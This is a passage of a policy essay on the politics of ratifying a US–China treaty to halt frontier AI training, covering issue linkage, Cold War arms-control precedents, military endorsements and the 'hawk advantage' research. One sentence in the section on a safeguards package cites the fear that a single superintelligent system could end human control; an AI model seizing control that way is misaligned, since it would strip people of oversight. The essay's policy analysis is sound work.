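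Chips are the oddest thing to offer in exchange for a halt, because the halt would restrict them. Ten buyers with 75,000 H200s each would own 750,000 chips. At full rated speed, an H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as an H100. Together, the chips could reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling on training in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about 22 minutes. They would never all work on one model, but the figure shows how much extra capacity inspectors would have to watch. If the treaty later collapsed, China could also resume training from a stronger position.

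### What Congress could demand

Members of Congress can link issues too, and they need not coordinate with the president. Their demands would usually push against Beijing's.

Congress has less power over arms sales to Taiwan than its members' speeches suggest. The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales and lets Congress vote to block them, but it gives Congress no way to force a sale the president has not proposed. Members who wanted the delayed package to go ahead would have to attach it to something the president needed. A halt would give them that opportunity, because its penalties and inspectors depend on a statute. Congress could use that statute to bar the administration from spending money on Chinese inspections until it has sent Congress the arms package.

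Senators could also consent to the treaty on the condition that the president certify, before ratifying it, that the United States had promised nothing on Taiwan in return. Chinese leaders might resent this condition, but they would not have to agree to it because it would bind only the president. The condition would also protect senators who voted yes from the charge that they had sold out Taiwan.

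On human rights, Congress has already limited what a president can offer. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Biden signed in December 2021, requires customs officers to presume that forced labour was involved in any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. An importer can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence". The Senate passed the act without objection, and its lead Republican sponsor, Marco Rubio, became Trump's Secretary of State in 2025.

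Trump cannot simply suspend the act as part of a bargain. He could end it early only by telling Congress that China had stopped its mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses there, which few members would believe. He could have customs officers enforce it less strictly, but members would have to infer this from seizure figures. The act lapses in December 2029 unless Congress renews it. If a halt treaty were in force by then, the renewal debate could become a test of whether Congress was going easy on China to protect the treaty.

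Trade gives Congress broader leverage. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, which gives its exports the same basic tariff rates as most countries' goods. Depending on its wording, such a law could bring back a yearly vote on China's status like the one Congress held in the 1990s.

### The Jackson–Vanik precedent

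That yearly vote came from a fight over Soviet emigration. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on educated citizens who emigrated, most of whom were Jews. That October the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union normal tariff rates, and the Soviet government agreed to settle debts from the Second World War. Senator Henry Jackson, who had just attached his demand for equal missile levels to the approval of SALT I, proposed denying normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Charles Vanik, an Ohio Democrat, took up the proposal in the House, which adopted it 319 to 80 in December 1973.

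Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, tried to settle the matter quietly with a deal in which Soviet leaders would let more people leave and Congress would allow the president to waive the restriction. In October 1974 Jackson announced the arrangement at the White House and told reporters he expected 60,000 emigrants a year. Soviet leaders objected because they had never agreed to a public number. Congress passed the amendment anyway, as part of the Trade Act of 1974, and separately capped new government loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 the Soviet government renounced the trade agreement.

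The amendment's effect on emigration is hard to judge. Nearly 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975, which suggests that the amendment backfired. The number then rose above 51,000 in 1979, when Brezhnev wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and fell below 1,000 in 1984, after détente had ended. Soviet leaders seem to have adjusted emigration to what they hoped to get from Washington. The cap on loans, which was a bigger loss to them than the tariffs, makes the amendment's own effect even harder to isolate.

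Arms control survived the quarrel. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974, between Jackson's press conference and the final vote. Soviet leaders gave up a trade agreement they could do without and kept talking about missiles, which were negotiated separately. The danger is greater for a halt because Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out. If that law included a condition on Uyghur detainees, Chinese leaders would have to accept the condition or lose the halt.

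The amendment later also applied to China. Presidents waived it every year from 1980, and after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 members of Congress used the annual renewal to attack Beijing's record. President Clinton agreed in 1993 to make renewal depend on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later because Chinese leaders had not given way and American exporters feared losing the market. Congress made China's trade status permanent in 2000.

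In 2012, Congress lifted Jackson–Vanik for Russia in the same law that imposed sanctions on Russian officials over the death in prison of Sergei Magnitsky, a lawyer who had exposed tax fraud. American exporters wanted the repeal and human rights campaigners wanted the sanctions, and combining the two brought in enough votes to pass the law.

### Could a trade make a halt possible?

The argument for linkage is that governments value things differently. If Washington wants a halt more than Beijing does, Beijing has little reason to accept inspectors without getting something in return. That could be a concession that Chinese leaders want and Americans can easily make. Putnam gives an example from 1978, when West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Each promise had domestic supporters who had been too weak to win alone, and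 each government used the other's promise to get its own adopted.

Linkage could help in the same way in the Senate. Farm-state Republicans have no particular reason to vote for a limit on AI, but they would find it harder to reject a treaty if $17 billion a year in crop sales depended on it. China, however, would have to both buy the crops and accept the halt. Its leaders would agree to that only if they wanted the halt themselves, in which case they might not need persuading.

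Critics of linkage reply that each added item creates its own opponents. Suppose every Democrat supported a halt, so it needed 11 Republicans. If the president also promised to let Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips, and six Democrats voted no for that reason, the treaty would need 17 Republicans, or 39 per cent of them instead of 25. The soybeans would have to attract six more Republicans just to offset those losses, which seems unlikely in a party full of China hawks. A concession on Taiwan would probably lose more votes in both parties.

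The end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 supports both arguments. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba after President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The second promise helped make the settlement possible. Kennedy insisted on secrecy because he thought the trade would look like weakness at home and a betrayal of an ally, and the public did not learn of it for years. A president who tried to make a secret trade over Taiwan would have a harder time, since the law now requires the State Department to report even non-binding deals to Congress if they matter to foreign policy. Officials could still leave out an unwritten promise, but a leak during a Senate debate would probably defeat the treaty.

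### When negotiators kept arms talks separate

American presidents have more often tried to keep arms control separate from other disputes. In July 1963 Khrushchev wanted to sign a non-aggression pact between the Western and Soviet alliances together with a ban on nuclear tests. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, would promise only to consult America's allies about the pact, partly because West Germany feared that it would amount to recognising East Germany. The negotiators finished the test ban in about ten days, and the Senate approved it that September. If the treaty had included the pact, senators would also have had to vote on the division of Germany.

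When Nixon took office in 1969, he wanted to hold back arms talks until Soviet leaders helped him in Vietnam and the Middle East. They mostly refused, but the talks opened that November anyway. In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Brezhnev still received him and signed SALT I. Both leaders wanted the agreement enough to go ahead with it while arming opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

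Making an agreement on one weapon depend on an agreement on another can be just as damaging. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would accept missile cuts only if Reagan confined his planned missile defences to the laboratory, and the summit collapsed. Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles the following February, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty in December. Other disputes remained when the Senate voted on the treaty, but the most serious, over Afghanistan, was easing, as Soviet troops had begun leaving 12 days earlier.

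The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how keeping other issues out of a deal can cause political trouble at home. Obama's negotiators left out Iran's missiles and the militias it armed, because Iran could have demanded more in return for including them. Opponents then attacked the deal for what it omitted. Obama also settled an old financial claim and obtained the release of American prisoners around the time the deal took effect in January 2016. The government flew $400 million in cash to Iran, and Republicans called it ransom. State Department officials later admitted that they had held the money back until the prisoners were on their way out. Voters and legislators will look for a trade even between legally separate agreements.

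These cases favour keeping concessions on other issues out of an AI treaty, but an American president cannot decide that alone. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials have thus withheld safety talks in disputes over Taiwan. If Congress forced the $14 billion arms package through while negotiators were drafting a halt, China could well walk out, and senators would then say that it cared more about Taiwan than about the danger from AI.

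Trade could still run alongside the treaty, provided each deal made sense without the other. Two months after SALT I, Nixon arranged $750 million of credit for Soviet grain purchases. Soviet buyers secured far more American wheat than officials had expected, at subsidised prices, and Americans who paid more for food afterwards blamed the deal. The Senate still easily approved the treaty on missile defences that August, in a vote that did not cover the wheat deal.

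A concession on chips would be easier to defend if it helped to enforce the halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep using chips in monitored data centres, so the United States could permit H200 sales on condition that each chip went to a declared site and stayed there. The laboratory that already has to check every shipment could record the serial numbers. Senators could then say they had traded an older chip for a better count of China's computing power. The count would cover only new imports, not the American chips smugglers had already brought in or the chips Huawei made in China, and it would depend on China's customs officers letting the chips in.

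## Would the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have to endorse a halt?

No law gives the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies a veto over a treaty. But senators have relied on their testimony in every big debate on nuclear limits since 1963, and the Pentagon has usually wanted something in return for its support. A better count of China's chips would win Senate votes only if American officials told senators it was reliable.

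### Why senators ask the generals

Few senators can judge how many warheads are enough or whether a satellite would detect a hidden missile, and much of the evidence is secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, can answer such questions under oath. Their approval also gives senators a defense at home if they are accused of trusting Beijing.

Officers make more persuasive witnesses than cabinet secretaries because they can disagree with the president. Federal law lets any of the Joint Chiefs make recommendations to Congress after informing the defence secretary. The Senate Armed Services Committee also asks nominees for senior posts to promise to give their personal views, even when these differ from the administration's.

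Intelligence officials would not have to endorse a halt. They estimate what violations they could detect and how soon, and the president and the Senate decide whether that is good enough. A discouraging estimate could still lead either of them to reject a halt.

The law requires a report from the State Department, rather than an endorsement from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Under section 2577 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State must tell Congress how far each part of a concluded arms control agreement can be verified. The chair or the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can demand a similar report on a proposal once one government has presented it to the other. A Republican in either post who opposed a halt could therefore force the State Department to assess a draft during negotiations.

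The Secretary must assume that the other country will use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. Negotiators could therefore get a more favourable report by banning specific methods in the text, such as disguising a data centre or splitting a cluster among several buildings. The law does not require the Secretary to find an agreement verifiable, and in 1999 Congress deleted the word "adequately" from its opening line. Lawyers could dispute whether the law covers commercial AI, since it belongs to the same 1961 act as the rule on limiting armaments, but senators would surely demand the report anyway.

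### The four safeguards of 1963

The Joint Chiefs opposed a test ban at the start of 1963. They told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in a memorandum that a ban on all nuclear tests would let the Soviet Union test secretly below the level American instruments could detect. In July, as the talks in Moscow approached, they considered a ban that left underground tests legal. They no longer insisted on inspections for a treaty of that kind, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963).

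The negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. Two days later General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the Secretary of State for advice before the hearings. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, he conceded that military considerations alone would not settle the matter.

In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they would accept a ban if it did not lock in an important Soviet advantage, if successful cheating would not seriously upset the military balance, and if the United States could withdraw quickly. If the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it had to bring compensating benefits elsewhere.

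The 1963 test ban treaty fell short of what the Joint Chiefs wanted. They believed that the Soviet Union led in very powerful bombs and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere, while Soviet scientists could close the American lead in small weapons by testing underground. But the Chiefs thought secret Soviet tests would bring only minor gains, and they were satisfied with the right to withdraw on 90 days' notice. They also thought diplomatic benefits would make up for the military disadvantages, because the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

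The Joint Chiefs supported ratification on condition that the government commit to four safeguards, which were programmes to limit the treaty's military disadvantages. The United States would run an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to attract good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. The Chiefs worried most that "euphoria" over the treaty would make the West neglect its defences.

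Senators also wanted a commitment from the president. After meeting the Senate's majority and minority leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, Kennedy sent them a letter giving "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, credits the letter with winning over Dirksen, a Republican, and with him the Senate.

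The treaty ended fallout over American towns but did not stop the arms race. The Chiefs gained a lot from the underground testing it still allowed. The United States carried out about 700 more tests underground before it stopped in 1992, and a Pentagon official told senators in 1971 that underground tests had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. The commitment to stay ready to test in the atmosphere weakened over time, because underground testing worked and readiness was expensive. President Ford reduced the commitment in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993.

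The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 even with safeguards attached. General Henry Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package", and the Senate added six safeguards to the terms of consent without objection. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, did not object to them. He and his allies still voted against the treaty, after the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had declined to guarantee the weapons without testing.

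### What New START cost

When the Obama administration sent the New START treaty to the Senate in May 2010, it sent with it a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on nuclear warheads and the factories and laboratories behind them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had organised the defeat of the test ban, wanted more. *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (The Moscow Times, 2010) reported that he told reporters in August that the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion more, though he denied naming a price. In November the administration raised its plan to about $85 billion, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories wrote that they were very pleased with it.

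In exchange, officials put their names to several judgements. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee that he, the Joint Chiefs and the commander of US Strategic Command, who runs the nuclear forces, all believed Russia could not gain a significant military advantage by cheating. They based this judgement as much on American strength as on inspections, according to the letter, which is quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010). Submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia built, and the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles.

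General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, said that without a treaty the Russians would be unconstrained and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing". The head of the Missile Defense Agency testified that the treaty did not limit his programme. Seven former heads of Strategic Command also backed the treaty, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2010).

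Republican senators had asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies) and two State Department reports, one on verification and one on Russia's past compliance, before they would vote. The administration delivered all three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. Intelligence officials also answered questions in closed hearings.

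They did not settle the argument. Christopher Bond of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, read the secret material and concluded that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. The Foreign Relations Committee read the same evidence and called the treaty "effectively verifiable". It admitted that the exact number of deployed warheads would remain hard to determine, but thought Russia had little reason to cheat.

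The committee's confidence came partly from random sampling. American inspectors could count the warheads on about ten Russian missiles a year. If one missile in ten carried illegal extra warheads and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile in a year (1 − 0.9^10) and a 96 per cent chance within three years. Sampling would help less with a halt, because inspectors can sample only the sites a government has declared.

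Kyl accepted the concessions but voted against the treaty. Thirteen other Republicans provided the votes to approve it. On the last day of debate, Kyl secured an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, requiring the president to certify that he intended to speed up work on costly weapons facilities, including a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos. Obama certified this, but in early 2012 his administration postponed the laboratory for at least five years, and it was never built as planned. Republicans who remember this would want funding for a halt's safeguards written into law before they voted on the halt.

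### What the Pentagon wants from AI

In 2026 the Pentagon wants more capable AI as fast as companies can make it. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The forces must be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and commanders may lose funding for exercises that don't use AI. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, and Hegseth may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices rather than AI behaving as intended, but either way he was telling officials not to wait.

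The armed forces depend heavily on private companies. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, while the memorandum relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. A halt would end much of that investment, even if it exempted military computers.

The same document gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept that wording without assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under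 a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Hegseth's officials objected to a supplier deciding the limits on lawful military operations. A ratified treaty would change what is lawful, so in principle a Pentagon that insists on "any lawful use" could accept limits approved by the Senate. But officials were prepared to give up one of the best available models rather than accept two restrictions, and a halt would restrict them far more.

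The intelligence agencies see AI in similar terms. In its yearly threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says China aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. The assessment gives AI much more space than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The office also says that humans must keep control of the machines and warns about autonomous weapons, so the agencies worry about more than losing to China. The section on AI doesn't estimate how well the agencies could count Chinese chips or spot a secret training run, which is what senators would most want to know.

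No serving member of the Joint Chiefs seems to have said publicly whether the United States should limit AI by agreement with China. Their chairman, General Dan Caine, talks about adapting to AI. He warned in September that autonomous systems would hunt American units (Stassis 2026, *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). Even the Shenzhen understanding on military AI reached the public through Bessent rather than an officer.

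### A package for a halt

If a president asked the Joint Chiefs to apply their 1963 conditions to a halt, the condition on cheating would be the hardest to meet. The United States leads in AI, so the treaty would not lock in a Chinese advantage, and negotiators could easily include a right to withdraw quickly. But the Chiefs accepted the test ban because a few secret explosions would hardly matter, whereas supporters of a halt say that one superintelligent system could end human control of the world. The greater the danger they describe, the harder it is for a general to testify that cheating would be tolerable. Supporters' best answer is that the draft sets its training limit below the level thought to be dangerous, but this would persuade only a general who trusted Scher and colleagues' estimate of that level.

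The president would then have to offer safeguards. The earlier bargains suggest what these might be.

| Possible promise | Earlier model | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for military AI | Underground tests, 1963 | The armed services |
| Funded ability to resume training | Readiness for atmospheric tests, 1963 | Officials who expect China to break out |
| A government AI laboratory | Weapons laboratories, 1963 | Scientists and the states where they work |
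| New monitoring of Chinese data centres | Better detection, 1963 | The intelligence agencies |
| Money for other weapons | Warhead and laboratory plan, 2010 | The armed services and their suppliers |

An exemption for military systems would be the provision most popular in the Pentagon, but it would also do the most damage. Letting the armed forces keep their existing models would do little harm, but letting them train new ones without limit would repeat what happened after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, when nuclear tests moved underground and the weapons kept improving. With China's military exempt too, each government could hide forbidden work in its military facilities. American officers have made such trades before. In the talks on the first START treaty, the Joint Staff kept sea-launched cruise missiles out of the text to avoid inspections, and in return the Soviet Union escaped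 inspections of one of its bombers.

Funding the ability to resume training would reassure officials who fear a sudden Chinese breakout. The government might keep 100,000 H100 chips powered and ready, with staff on call. At full rated speed, these chips perform about 10^20 operations a second, enough to pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours and finish a run of 10^26 in about twelve days. China would presumably keep a similar reserve. Neither government could then feel secure, since a crisis over Taiwan might lead both to resume training within a day. A reserve that was switched off, sealed and monitored by inspectors from both countries would take longer to restart and would be easier for both governments to accept.

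A government laboratory would keep researchers from moving abroad or into secret projects. It could work on safety, inspection methods and defences against cyberattack, but not on better ways to train general models, because the draft bans that research. Some of the permitted work would also help to build stronger models, so China would want to know what the laboratory was doing.

Funding satellites and analysts to watch Chinese data centres is the one promise that would clearly strengthen the halt. The 1963 test ban treaty took effect on 10 October, and a week later the United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites, which could detect nuclear explosions in space. But Chinese leaders might think the surveillance was meant to identify targets, especially under a draft that allows strikes on forbidden projects.

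Giving the Pentagon more money for ships, missiles and drones would leave the AI limits intact, but it would irritate Beijing and the Democrats who want a halt partly to calm the rivalry. The drones would also need AI, which would renew the pressure for exemptions. With any concession, it is hard to offer the Pentagon something it values without allowing what the treaty was meant to stop.

### Can a president simply overrule them?

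Presidents command the armed forces, and a determined one can do a lot against advice. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 although the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using them.

Replacing officials is easier still. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, along with the head of the navy. He replaced Brown with Caine, a retired officer who had held none of the posts the law normally requires, and the Senate confirmed Caine by 60 votes to 25. Trump fired the director of the NSA that April. In August Hegseth removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts had doubted that American bombing had done lasting damage to Iran's nuclear programme. A president willing to do this could surely find a chairman who would testify for a halt.

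Senators might not believe the new chairman. They value military testimony because officers are free to oppose a treaty, so an endorsement from a general appointed to support it would give them much less protection at the next election. A replacement would also need a majority in the Senate and would face questions about the treaty at the confirmation hearing. The president couldn't silence retired officers by replacing them. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the SALT II talks, retired in 1979 so that he could testify against the treaty. The Chiefs gave it only lukewarm support.

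Even a popular president can find the Joint Chiefs of Staff hard to ignore. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years without first asking the Chiefs. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told him soon afterwards that they thought it unwise, and the idea faded. Few if any major arms control treaties have won the Senate's consent while the Chiefs openly opposed them.

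Congress can go around the Pentagon if it does not need the 67 Senate votes that a treaty requires. In 1992 it added a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests to a spending bill, over the objections of George H. W. Bush's administration. Bush signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, a month before the election. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. The Cold War was over by 1992 and Russia had already stopped testing, so Congress was taking a much smaller risk than it would with AI. Still, if an AI halt began as a short pause in a spending bill, it would be more important that the generals not oppose it publicly than that they endorse it.

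## Does it take a hawkish president to sell limits with a rival?

Senators who cannot judge a treaty themselves may consider who signed it as well as what the generals say. Richard Nixon, who had built his career on opposing communism, flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. The trip was popular, and "only Nixon could go to China" became a proverb. It means that a hawk, a leader known for favouring confrontation, loses less political support by making peace with an enemy than a dove, who is known for favouring compromise.

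### What a signature tells people

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi 1998) models the proverb that only Nixon could go to China. Presidents have specialists and secret intelligence, so they know more than voters about whether a deal is wise. Voters also don't know exactly how much a president wants a deal for its own sake. A dove may sign a deal because it is good or because doves like deals. Hawks dislike deals, so when a hawk signs one, voters infer that it must be good.

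Suppose that half of all possible deals with a rival are good. A dove signs every good deal and 60 per cent of the bad ones, while a hawk signs 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones.

| President | Good deals signed, out of 50 | Bad deals signed, out of 50 | Chance that a signed deal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 50 | 30 | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% |
| Hawk | 45 | 5 | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |

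A senator who wanted to be three-quarters sure that a deal was good would approve the hawk's deal and reject the dove's, even if the two texts were identical. But the hawk's caution leaves five good deals unsigned.

The result depends on how suspicious people are to begin with. If only 10 possible deals in 100 are good, the dove signs 10 good ones and 54 bad ones, so a signed deal has a 16 per cent chance of being good. The hawk signs nine of each, so a senator who starts out that doubtful about China would give even a hawk's treaty only a 50 per cent chance of being good.

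In a 1995 draft of their paper, Cukierman and Tommasi say such reversals are likely when the policy change is large and rare, needs public approval, and will have results only in the distant future, so that voters have to judge by the proposal itself. A halt meets all of these conditions. They also conclude that parties usually carry out the moderate versions of their own ideas, while extreme versions are more likely to come from their opponents. They note exceptions, such as Margaret Thatcher, who sold off British state industries just as her party's ideology would suggest.

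Hawks may have a second advantage. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two distrustful governments that learn over two rounds whether they can cooperate. It notes that a hawkish party that tries diplomacy also moves towards the political centre, where it may gain votes, while a dove who does the same looks more extreme.

### A fictional president in the Arctic

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested whether voters reason this way. In April and May 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional President Richards, who was in a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. The story randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and separately as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn American troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, while the rest read that he had kept the existing policy.

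Making peace raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, they punished both presidents, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded with friendship, the hawk's approval rose but the dove still lost support. Respondents were also more confident that the hawk's gesture served the national interest, and more likely to see him as a moderate.

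With about 300 people in each of the four main groups, the margin of error on the 23-point gap is roughly 11 points either way, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The story resembles a halt more closely than most because the rival was China, but Richards made a one-sided gesture that he could reverse within weeks, whereas a halt would bind both countries and stop part of an industry. Respondents were also told plainly what sort of president he was, which real voters may not know. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were hawks or doves, about half were unsure, perhaps because the question did not define the words.

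Other studies mostly agree. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), a review with two case studies, cites several surveys and histories in which hawks won more support for cooperation. Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks are more sceptical. They found that Americans generally have weaker images of the two parties on foreign policy than on domestic issues, so a Republican may gain little from the party label alone.

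The foreign leader's reputation matters too. Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020) describes a November 2019 survey of another 1,455 people by Mattes and Weeks. Respondents were more likely to disapprove of making peace when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its word.

### The price a dove pays

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a mathematical model and four historical cases to examine what a dovish president must concede to win the Senate's consent. In the model, a dovish president wants to cut arms whether or not the rival will cheat, so the president's signature cannot reassure a wavering senator, but an endorsement from an expert colleague who has seen the intelligence can. That colleague is usually more hawkish than the rest of the Senate and may withhold the endorsement until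 the president offers something in return, typically more spending on weapons the treaty does not limit.

Senators know that the president made concessions to win the expert's endorsement, but they can still learn from it. The expert would demand much larger concessions to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so the size of the concessions helps senators judge how safe the treaty is. Kreps and colleagues conclude that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, but would have had to make larger concessions to win support.

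Nixon conceded little to win support for SALT I. When the Joint Chiefs asked for new weapons in return for their support, he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that he and Nixon were determined to make these investments anyway. Jimmy Carter needed Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, to endorse SALT II. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter held out through the summer of 1979, then announced about 4 per cent on 12 December, shortly before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stalled the treaty.

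The second pair of cases is a closer comparison. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia on strategic warheads had no inspection system of its own, and John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. Barack Obama's New START set somewhat lower limits and added new inspections, yet 26 senators voted against it even after he had promised billions for nuclear modernisation. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said that Bush could have told legislators "trust us", but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

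Two pairs of treaties cannot prove the theory. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had also made any agreement with Moscow harder for Obama to sell. Since 1945, Republican presidents have also won larger majorities for their arms treaties, but the Senate's approval rates for Republicans' and Democrats' treaties are not significantly different.

A dovish president would probably have to make more concessions to win ratification of a halt than of these treaties. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups care about nuclear arms control. On a subject such as trade, many groups lobby and inform Congress, so a president has more people to satisfy and less of an information advantage over Congress. AI companies understand their own models better than the White House does, and senators could hear from them directly. The model also implies that a dove must concede more as the political parties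 move apart.

### Nixon and Carter

Nixon's record supports the proverb that only Nixon could go to China, with some qualifications. He worked hard to win over conservatives before his 1972 trip to Moscow, and told an aide, Alexander Haig, to approach senators and opinion makers on the right one by one. Haig wrote to Kissinger during the summit that the Republican right would cause difficulties but had "nowhere else to go." John Ashbrook, a conservative Ohio congressman who ran against Nixon in that year's primaries partly over China, got few votes.

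Nixon's success may have a simpler explanation than voters taking a hawk's signature as evidence that a deal is good. Democrats already wanted better relations with the communist powers, and Republicans did not want to damage their own president. A hawk's deal therefore starts with support from both parties, whether or not anyone draws conclusions about its quality. Both explanations predict an easy vote, so we can't tell from his success which is right.

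Carter, a dovish president, completed the opening to China that Nixon had begun. Nixon's visit to Beijing ended in a joint statement that needed no vote in Congress. Carter established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, again without asking the Senate for consent. By then, though, many American hawks saw Beijing as a useful partner against Moscow.

Carter had more trouble with the Soviet Union. According to Goldfien, he came to fear being called soft on communism if he negotiated. Approval of his Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Ronald Reagan's rose once Reagan began to negotiate seriously.

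### Reagan and the INF Treaty

Reagan had opposed détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, since at least 1976, when he attacked President Gerald Ford over it in the Republican primaries. In November 1981 he offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the medium-range missiles it already had. Many observers thought his officials had chosen the offer because Moscow would refuse it. Moscow did refuse, and when American missiles began arriving in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out.

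Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, eventually accepted more than Reagan had first asked for. The INF Treaty, which the two leaders signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Many of Reagan's oldest allies were appalled. The conservative magazine *National Review* called the coming deal "Reagan's suicide pact". Howard Phillips, who ran the Conservative Caucus, a pressure group, described Reagan as a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Newspaper advertisements compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who gave way to Hitler at Munich. Nixon and Kissinger jointly warned in April 1987 that removing the missiles without further conditions could weaken the Western alliance. Of the six main Republican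 candidates to succeed Reagan, only Vice President George H. W. Bush firmly supported the treaty before the signing.

The critics had serious arguments. Soviet conventional forces in Europe were larger than NATO's, and American missiles that could reach Soviet territory helped offset this. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's commander, opposed the treaty for that reason. Others expected the Soviet government to hide missiles, or complained that each country could keep the warheads and guidance systems it removed from its missiles.

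Days before the signing, Reagan answered on television that some of his opponents had in effect accepted that war was inevitable. The remark offended conservatives, but few senators joined the revolt. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate and one of the candidates who had hesitated, endorsed the treaty later that month. Bush, who had supported it early, won the 1988 nomination.

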